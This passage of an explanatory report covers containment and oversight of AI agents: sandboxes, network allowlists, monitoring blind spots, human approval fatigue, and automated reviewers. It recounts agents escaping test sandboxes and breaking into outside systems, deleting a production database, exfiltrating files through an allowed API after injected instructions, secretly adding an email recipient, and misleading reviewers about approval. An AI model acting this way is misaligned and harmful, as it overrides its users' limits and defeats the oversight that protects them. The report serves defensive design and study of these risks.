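Tools can also have effects that their names don't reveal. A refund tool might also cancel the customer's subscription or send the order history to an outside fraud-detection company. The checker receives an order number and an amount, and approves the call. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests that each tool should come with a description of everything it may read, change or send, so that the checker can compare these effects with the policy. This helps only while the description is complete. If the tool's supplier later starts forwarding data, the name and arguments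 may stay the same, and the checker will keep approving calls based on an outdated description.

An approval can remain in force after the conditions that justified it have changed. Suppose the supervisor approves the $40 refund for the plate, but the payment waits in a queue overnight and the customer's bank reverses the original charge before it goes out. The approval is still on record, so the shop pays the customer back twice. To prevent this, the system has to record the conditions the approval depended on and check them again immediately before it pays.

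A lost reply from the payment service can cause the same double payment, because the agent can't tell whether the refund went through. Ordinary software repeats the request with the same identification number so that the service can recognise a duplicate. An agent may instead change its plan and send two refunds of $20, which look like new requests. Withdrawing the agent's permission would stop further attempts but would not show whether the first one succeeded. Until the service confirms the outcome, the shop should count the $40 as spent.

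Agents that share a limit can exceed it by acting at the same time. If two agents handle the same order at once, both may see $20 left under the limit and both may pay it out. To prevent this, the software that keeps the total has to check the remaining amount and reserve it in a single step, before either payment starts.

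## Sandboxes and network boundaries

Rules about individual tool calls work well for a refund tool with two inputs but badly for a shell tool, because one command can start other programs, and those programs can do nearly anything the user's account allows. A sandbox limits what all these programs can reach, so nobody has to predict what a particular command will do. In Codex, for example, the test runners and package managers that the agent starts inherit its limits, according to OpenAI's user guide *Sandbox*.

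A sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network, because an agent with an open network could send out every file it can read, and one with no limits on files could wipe the disk without going online.

### From operating-system rules to virtual machines

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or contact a website. Each request to the kernel is called a system call. Sandboxes differ mainly in what they put between the agent's programs and the host machine's kernel.

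The lightest kind of sandbox runs the agent's programs on the user's normal system and has the kernel apply extra rules to them. Claude Code and Codex both do this, with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. In Claude Code's sandbox, programs can read files and can write inside the workspace, the folder the agent is working in, but they have no network access by default. The agent can still ruin everything in the workspace. It can also leave a harmful line in a script that the developer later runs outside the sandbox. Because the agent's programs use the machine's real kernel, a flaw in that kernel could let one escape the sandbox.

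A container gives programs their own file system and view of the machine, but an ordinary container still shares the host's kernel. For this reason, iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes that containers "don't contain". Engineers reduce the risk by filtering system calls to the kernel. A Linux feature called seccomp rejects calls a program doesn't need. gVisor goes further by acting as a substitute kernel, which handles most of the container's calls itself and passes few to the host's kernel. An agent in such a container can still destroy the container's contents and misuse any service it can reach. If it escaped, it might gain access to a server that also runs other customers' work.

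A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual machines and keeps them apart. An agent that takes complete control of its virtual machine still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, or in one of the few channels to the host, to reach the host. Until it does, it can damage only the folders the user has shared with it and whatever it can reach over the network. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms, and Anthropic says two of them would survive a complete takeover of the virtual machine because they operate outside its kernel.

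This ranking assumes other settings are equal. A virtual machine with open internet access and the user's whole home folder is more dangerous than a light sandbox with one project folder and no network. Software also has to check shared folders carefully, because a link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it. Anthropic advises following the link first and then checking where it leads.

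Setting up a sandbox can weaken the security of the machine around it. On Linux, the sandboxing tool bubblewrap may need user namespaces, which let an ordinary program act as an administrator within a private area. Some versions of Ubuntu restrict them. OpenAI recommends a profile that makes an exception for bubblewrap, and suggests lifting the restriction for the whole machine only if the profile doesn't work. iximiuz Labs warns that using user namespaces to make containers safer may instead weaken security.

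A sandbox may also reveal more to an agent than its designers expect. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

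### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic isolates each of its three main agent products in a different way, based partly on how well the typical user can judge what the agent is about to do.

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files last for one session. The user's computer is never at risk, so Anthropic's main concern is to protect its own systems and isolate customers from one another. Any instructions that an attacker plants in the container disappear with it, whereas an agent with a lasting workspace or memory may reload them every time it starts. But in this setup Claude can't work on the user's own files or build up a project over weeks.

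Claude Code runs on the developer's machine. At first it could read files freely but needed approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the prompts, and Anthropic added the operating-system sandbox. Permission prompts then fell by 84 percent. This figure does not directly measure harm, but it suggests that most of the actions people had been approving did not need access to anything outside the workspace.

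Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to know whether a shell command deletes the right files, so it runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The user's passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine, in the host's protected store. The virtual machine gets only a token for the current session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login.

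In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could exempt a command from running there. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command must run inside it, so a careless approval or a persuasive planted instruction can let a command run outside. Cowork's original design was safer in this respect, but Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine, and it considers the loss of security minimal.

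Anthropic also moved Cowork's local tool servers to the host, partly because some of them have to work with other programs there. This seems a larger concession, because an agent that can call a powerful tool on the host can do damage there without escaping the virtual machine. The company treats these servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

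Some code can also run before any boundary applies. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a downloaded project run code before the developer agreed to trust the project. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, and those settings could contain commands. It now waits for the developer's consent before reading them.

### Codex inside OpenAI

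*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the settings the company uses for its own staff. Codex has three sandbox modes. The first lets the agent read files, the second also lets it write in the workspace, and the third removes the sandbox. OpenAI's administrators allow only the first two, and employees can't override this restriction. An automated reviewer receives requests to go beyond the sandbox and can approve some of them without interrupting anybody.

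Codex's network rules allow it to contact expected sites, block it from contacting prohibited ones, and require approval for all others. Its web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of contacting live websites. Login credentials stay in the operating system's protected store.

OpenAI also lists harmless commands that may run outside the sandbox without approval, such as viewing a proposed code change or checking the state of a server. These commands only read, but reading can expose secrets if the employee's account has access to them. Someone therefore has to decide how broad each exception to the sandbox should be.

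| Product | Isolation | Overhead | What the user has to judge | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Starting a container | Nothing | The container |
| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox | Very low | Shell commands that need approval | The local workspace |
| Claude Cowork | Local virtual machine | Starting a virtual machine | Which folders and tools to share | Shared folders, plus any added tools |
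| Codex at OpenAI | Operating-system sandbox with fixed company settings | Probably very low, as it uses the same kind of mechanism | Requests that the automated reviewer doesn't settle | Writable folders, plus whatever the permitted outside commands can reach |

OpenAI sensibly doesn't let its engineers switch the sandbox off, even though they can read shell commands at least as well as the average Claude Code user. Expertise helps people judge a command if they stop to look at it, but experts are often in a hurry. Grigorev, who runs technical courses, had switched off his agent's permission checks before he lost his database.

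### What an allowed destination permits

Egress control usually relies on an allowlist, which names the destinations a program may contact and blocks all others. Suppose a company lets its agent contact a code-hosting site to download software libraries. The same site also accepts uploads, comments and new public projects, so the agent can now publish the company's code there. If F(d) is the set of functions available at destination d, a list of n destinations permits:

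F(d₁) ∪ F(d₂) ∪ … ∪ F(dₙ)

The company sees only the n names on the list. If one of those sites later adds a file-sharing feature, the agent's access grows even though nobody has edited the list.

Anthropic learned from an outside disclosure about Claude Cowork that attackers could steal data through an allowed destination. Cowork needs Anthropic's own API to function, so the API was on its allowlist. Hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files through that API to an attacker's Anthropic account. The egress control checked only the destination, so it let the files through. The same control would have stopped the company's phishing exercise, where the credentials went to an unknown address. Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that covers everything the destination can do.

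To fix the problem, Anthropic added a proxy that inspects requests to its API and passes only those carrying the session's own token. The check had to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork requests from those of any other customer.

Anthropic also concludes from the case that widely used isolation software is more dependable than a new component, because it has survived years of attacks. The hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have all been dependable, while an allowlist proxy that the company wrote itself failed. But the fix is also a new component, and it sits next to the code it is supposed to restrain, so it would be exposed if an agent took control of the virtual machine.

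OpenAI's sample settings for Codex allow every address ending in openai.com, which covers far more functions than Codex needs. OpenAI also ties Codex logins to its company account, which may prevent some misuse, but a narrower list would reduce the opportunities for it. Where possible, a company should allow only particular operations at a destination, such as downloading from one package library, and use an account there that can't publish anything.

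### What security teams can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors each computer for signs of an attack. This software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears to it as a single process, because the isolation that confines the agent also blocks outside monitoring. Business customers' security teams asked Anthropic about this when they evaluated the product.

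Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is no substitute for live monitoring. Logs read after a leak can help explain it but can't stop it. They may not even reveal the leak if planted instructions led an agent to send data through a permitted route, because the log will show a successful, authorised request.

Lighter isolation makes Codex easier to monitor, because its commands run as ordinary processes that endpoint software can observe. This software can detect that a process started or a file changed, but not what the user had asked for. OpenAI therefore also uses logs from Codex itself, which record the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network requests. When an alert comes in, another AI agent reads these logs and assesses for the security team whether Codex was doing its job, making a harmless mistake or causing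 a real problem.

A company that needs the stronger isolation can regain some visibility by monitoring activity from outside the virtual machine. Network requests have to leave the machine and changes to shared folders appear on the host, so ordinary software can record both. These records are harder for the agent to alter than logs kept inside the machine, but they don't show what the agent did between requests.

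### Changes after the 2026 test incidents

Containment became more urgent in the summer of 2026, after several incidents during tests in which developers and government testers measured models' hacking skills with the usual safeguards off. In Anthropic's tests, an outside partner had left internet access on by mistake. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in its tests, and agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July, OpenAI models escaped from supposedly sealed sandboxes and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

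Anthropic responded with a set of practices for itself and every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. A test environment has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the environment. Testers check this configuration before every evaluation to prevent the mistake behind Anthropic's own incidents.

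Before the real test, the model should also examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise this exercise closely, with internet access disabled and ideally inside a second sandbox.

Anthropic recommends testing a sandbox with many escape attempts before an evaluation, because the evaluation may involve thousands of runs. If a model escapes in one attempt out of 200, ten trial attempts would have only a 5 percent chance of revealing the problem, but an evaluation of 1,000 independent runs would have a 99 percent chance of at least one escape. Testers would need about 600 attempts for a 95 percent chance of finding the problem before the evaluation.

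Testers should also now write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the network, the old statement becomes false, as it did in Anthropic's incidents, but the new instruction still applies.

Anthropic also reviewed recent internal evaluations of its unreleased models. It found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox software to reach something off-limits outside. Models had exploited various configuration mistakes, but without compromising outside systems. This suggests that checking configurations carefully would prevent more trouble at Anthropic than stronger isolation would. The company still moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation, and the escape at OpenAI shows why a correctly configured sandbox may not be enough.

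OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for any code a model writes and for software that an attack could compromise while it processes the model's output. The company removed shared services that might be vulnerable, which matters because a service that many sandboxes can reach is part of each one's boundary. It also designed its network so that breaking one component doesn't by itself open a route to the internet. Work with its Astra models has to meet the strictest requirements. In August, a significant number of projects were still waiting to move to the new environments.

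All three organisations now combine isolation with monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened its internet controls, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered their design before resuming most of them around the start of October.

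Governments have begun to recommend similar measures. Australian guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, advises testers to use short-lived credentials and rehearse an emergency shutdown, and warns them not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It doesn't cover agents in everyday use.

### How strong the boundary has to be

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and nobody had planted a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost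 about $50 in computing. If the runs were independent, success in all 12 means the model's true success rate under these conditions is very likely above 78 percent.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might well have noticed an intrusion that lasted five hours. OpenAI's monitoring would pause the work at most about an hour after detecting a problem, which is fast enough to interrupt an attack like this one if it detects the attack early. That would be far too slow to stop an accidental deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

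Zero Energy is also a network, not a sandbox. A company network has many computers, accounts and services, any of which may have a weakness, while a good sandbox exposes very little. The result therefore doesn't show that Astra could escape from a well-built virtual machine. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, provides better evidence on that question. OpenAI had its strongest models attack its new defences, and the findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. OpenAI was looking for such flaws so that it could fix them, but the escapes still matter because virtual machines had been the strongest of the three kinds of isolation.

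The most direct lesson from Zero Energy is that a sandbox for an agent as capable as Astra should have no route to the internal network, except to the few services its task requires. Many companies defend the edge of their network strongly and place more trust in what is inside. If such an agent gets a foothold there, the company should assume it could compromise every system on the network, unless there is good evidence that a particular system would resist it.

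Boundaries also need retesting with each new generation of models. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that less than eight months later, two models had completed a much harder simulation, which the institute had expected to last "for a lot longer". GPT-5.6 Sol had never completed it, but that was weak evidence of what its successors could do. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

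Companies that use only public models with their safeguards on have some time, but perhaps not much. AISI found that recent models anyone can download matched the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, downloadable models, whose safeguards users can remove, could reach Astra's level by about mid-2027.

Few agents will need the strictest isolation. For a coding agent that might delete the wrong folder, an operating-system sandbox with no network access prevents most of the damage with almost no downside. An agent that reads material from strangers needs tighter control of outbound network traffic, and it belongs in a virtual machine if its user can't judge shell commands. Tests of a highly capable model's hacking skills need an offline environment with several barriers and a monitor that can stop the run. Agents with strong hacking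 skills and ordinary jobs fall in between. Their owners should assume that a determined escape attempt might succeed, and keep irreplaceable data and powerful credentials off any machine the agent would reach first after escaping.

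## Human approval before an action runs

An agent sometimes has a good reason to act outside its sandbox, for instance to update a live database, and most products then ask the user for approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports that 15 of the 21 production agent systems in a survey by Wang and colleagues rely on some form of approval while the agent runs. The harness holds the proposed action, shows it to the user and runs it only if she agrees. Approval helps only if she can tell what she is agreeing to and is still paying attention.

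### What makes an approval valid

If an agent tries to delete a storage volume, as the one at PocketOS did, the approval request should state the real effect, such as "Delete the production database and all its backups", as well as the line of code that would do it. Ordinary software should write this text from the tool call, because the agent's own description may be wrong or under an attacker's control. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address without mentioning it. Fifteen language models standing in for the user all approved the email when they saw the agent's description, and all refused it when trusted software listed both recipients. The experiment involved no people, but a person reading the agent's description couldn't have noticed the extra recipient either.

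The request also has to reach someone with the knowledge and authority to judge it. Kodathala and colleagues describe an agent that twice asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both times it asked the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner. The answer should arrive through a channel the agent can't write to, such as the owner's phone, because otherwise the agent can approve its own request.

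Approval should cover one exact action. Under European payment rules, the code that confirms an online payment works only for the amount and payee the customer saw. Similarly, approval to delete one volume shouldn't work for another. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, the software that agents run on, and could test eight of them for this. In four of those eight, something could change the action after it was approved and before it ran.

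An approval should work only once and expire soon, since the facts behind it can change, as with the refund that waited overnight. If nobody answers, the system should refuse the action, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Otherwise an agent could act without approval by asking while everyone is asleep. The system should also limit how often an agent may ask, since a tired owner may eventually say yes to make the requests stop. Of the seven runtimes where Kodathala and colleagues could measure this, none limited the number of requests within a run.

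### Showing the consequence

An approval request can describe an action accurately and still omit what a reviewer needs to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

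Hossain and colleagues tested what helps by having 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
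| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked in a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Linking the facts may have helped further, but with only 20 people per version, the difference could be chance. Linking made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either version. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although judging requests was their only task. In real use, the prompt could also lack the statement of the consequence, because the monitoring software it depends on detected only 89 percent of violations in a separate test.

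According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical approval prompt shows only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In the same paper's collection of 290 incident reports, weak user review contributed to 105. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of these, and the user had switched on automatic approval in 80.

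### How people treat frequent prompts

Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier data. By August 2026 they approved 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful users can also have a high approval rate. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 99 percent of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves requests from Codex at about that rate.

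A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts switched off, and 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Many have written rules that let any Python program run without approval, which permits nearly everything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI. One employee's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no restrictions.

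Some developers admit to approving actions without careful review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 21 percent said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents probably overstate how careful they are. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was only slightly lower, at 61 percent, among those who carefully checked the agent's code. Checking the code can't replace reviewing actions, because a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

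Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can work when an agent slowly drifts from its task, but not when a deletion is as fast as the one at PocketOS.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous permission request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

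Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a separate model that judges each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers blocked only six commands that the reviewer allowed.

With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6 percent by only about two points either way, but the study's design leaves more room for doubt. Anthropic published the result in the post announcing that automated review would become the default in Claude Code, so it had a commercial reason to want human review to look bad. The testers were also not working on their own systems and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer protecting her company's only database would probably check commands more carefully, though nobody knows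 how much more.

This objection applies less to the fall from 17 to 5 percent, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Independent experiments give higher figures. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these overreaching actions. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the simplest prompt refused 45 percent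 of unsafe requests.

Part of the gap probably comes from how often the requests were bad. More than a third were bad in Yan's experiment and half in the other, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. People who almost never find a problem tend to stop looking. Real work is much closer to Anthropic's setup in this respect, so the independent figures are likely too optimistic for a developer in the middle of a long day.

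### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Approval prompts have the same problem because approving takes one click, while refusing requires working out what is wrong.

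People are also poor judges of their own vigilance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect that passed the supplied checks. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Asking them "Are you sure?" would therefore have achieved little.

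A visible failure made the programmers more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that an accident may not make a team permanently careful.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse over time because people who leave the work to agents lose the skills they need to check it. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for authority to act partway through a plan that is already running. The difference is real, but much of their evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes from other uses of AI and from people's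 own reports. The evidence for short-term inattention is stronger.

### Fewer requests, at plans and irreversible steps

Careful approval takes more time than people have. In the illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, each of the 720 actions outside the sandbox would have interrupted the user. At 33 seconds each, roughly the time people needed with the best prompt in the earlier experiment, reviewing them would take 6.6 hours. If only ten were hard to undo, someone could review just those for five minutes each and finish in under an hour.

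Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of requests for single actions. The difference suggests that users read plans and have opinions about them, though it doesn't measure how many more dangers they catch, since a user may reject a plan to get a simpler design. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent) or chosen a poor approach (54 percent). Only 34 percent named a risky or destructive command as a reason. By reviewing a plan, users can find the first two problems early, when they are easy to fix.

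An agent may not follow the plan a person approved, so the harness should turn the approved plan into permissions and require a new approval request for any step outside it. A plan can also look sound but rest on false information. Grigorev agreed with the agent's suggestion to run `terraform destroy` because neither had noticed that the list of resources was out of date. Irreversible steps therefore need their own approval just before they run, with a fresh check of what they will affect.

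*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for running scientific computing jobs with agents that need the user's approval for some actions. The agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. It always has to ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, because its own settings are stored there and changing them could remove the need for approval. It also has to ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

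Yan's experiment suggests that showing people fewer prompts doesn't ensure that they reject actions that go beyond the task. One group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 81 percent of the rules, and their prompts fell from 18 to about 11. But they blocked only about 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the task, because they approved two thirds of those that reached them. People who had to decide on every action approved 40 percent of the actions beyond the task. Perhaps writing the rules made the first group feel protected. Eighteen actions may also be too few for fatigue to set in, so the experiment can't show what fewer prompts would do over a full working day. Approval requests have to be more informative as well as less frequent.

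Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so the harness shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. They also want users to be able to specify whether a refusal applies to one action or to the whole approach. If a user rejects a deletion command without specifying this, the agent may try another.

A company can check whether its reviewers are still paying attention by occasionally planting a fake dangerous request, much as Anthropic did. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, different duties or more training. They acknowledge that this is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results. Reviewers who know that someone is counting their misses might start refusing every request.

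### A second person for the gravest actions

Some actions justify asking two people. If each reviewer misses a dangerous action with probability m, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is:

m × m = m²

If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of cases independently, both will miss only 1 percent. At the 86.4 percent miss rate from Anthropic's experiment, both will still miss about 75 percent. A second approval therefore helps a lot when the reviewers are careful, but very little when both approve by reflex.

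Two approvers' mistakes will rarely be independent, because people who read the same misleading prompt tend to overlook the same thing. Each may also rely on the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which university students doing a simulated flight task followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present.

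The second person should decide before seeing the first person's answer, and ideally look at different evidence, to keep the reviews separate. For example, before an agent deletes a production volume, one reviewer could confirm that a recent backup works while the other asks the team that owns the data whether anyone still needs it. Mitchell and colleagues add that a reviewer shouldn't benefit from the approval, which rules out an engineer who needs the deletion to finish her own task.

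All this takes time, so it makes sense only for rare actions such as deleting production data or making a very large payment. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues already require additional human review for high-risk code changes.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

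The law does not require approval before every action, and it covers only high-risk systems, which CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* describes as those used in sensitive areas where they can affect people's rights or safety. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count, while a coding agent on a developer's laptop usually would not.

These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies the technical standards and guidelines they need before the rules take effect.

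Those standards will have to require more than awareness. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70 percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the other developers. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents differs from knowing about automation bias, but the result gives little reason to think that a warning about that bias in the manual will make people review actions more carefully.

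### Blame and accountability

Some critics think that approval mainly shifts blame to users. Mitchell and colleagues write that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, and that vendors tell them to double-check the agent's work while giving them almost no way to do this well. The law could add to this burden. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the provider's instructions. A developer who approves her sixtieth prompt of the day could be held responsible for a command that the vendor showed her as a single line of code.

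The opposing view is that someone has to answer for what an agent does. For that, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. The developer at her sixtieth prompt could influence the action but probably didn't understand it. Better records wouldn't solve this. Kodathala and colleagues built a design that produces a signed receipt proving that the owner's device approved a particular action, but the receipt can't prove that the owner read the request.

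Accountability requires a person, but that person need not be the one who approved the action. Whoever gave the agent a token that could delete production data had time to think about that choice, and the vendor chose what the approval prompt would show. It is fair to hold an approver responsible when the request was clear, she had time to check it and she could refuse without being punished for the delay. Few of the prompts that users now see meet that standard, but a well-designed request to delete a production database could. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though its testers did so badly.

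## Automated review before an action runs

An automated reviewer is a separate model that judges actions in place of a person, and fatigue doesn't affect its performance. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, while the reviewer's block rate stayed level. The reviewer also responds within seconds, so an agent can run overnight without waiting for a person.

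Anthropic described auto mode for Claude Code, its version of automated review, in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, new terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default.

### How auto mode handles an action

Auto mode sends only some of the agent's actions to the reviewer:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without review. So do commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer.
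2. The agent can also edit files inside the project without review, since the developer can inspect those edits later with version control.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. A fast filter answers yes or no without any reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags an action, the reviewer reads the same material again and reasons step by step before answering. This second answer is final.

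Most actions pass the filter, so the slow check is rarely necessary.

The reviewer follows written rules, which by default list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass-deleting cloud storage, disabling logging and searching for usable tokens. The PocketOS agent, which ran in Cursor, searched for a token and then deleted a storage volume, so a reviewer with these rules would have had two chances to stop it.

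A user's request overrides most of the rules only if it explicitly asks for the action. In Anthropic's example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. Other rules, such as the one against sending secrets to outsiders, apply whatever the user says.

### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because they could mislead the reviewer. For example, an agent trying to finish its task might write that "the user implicitly approved it earlier".

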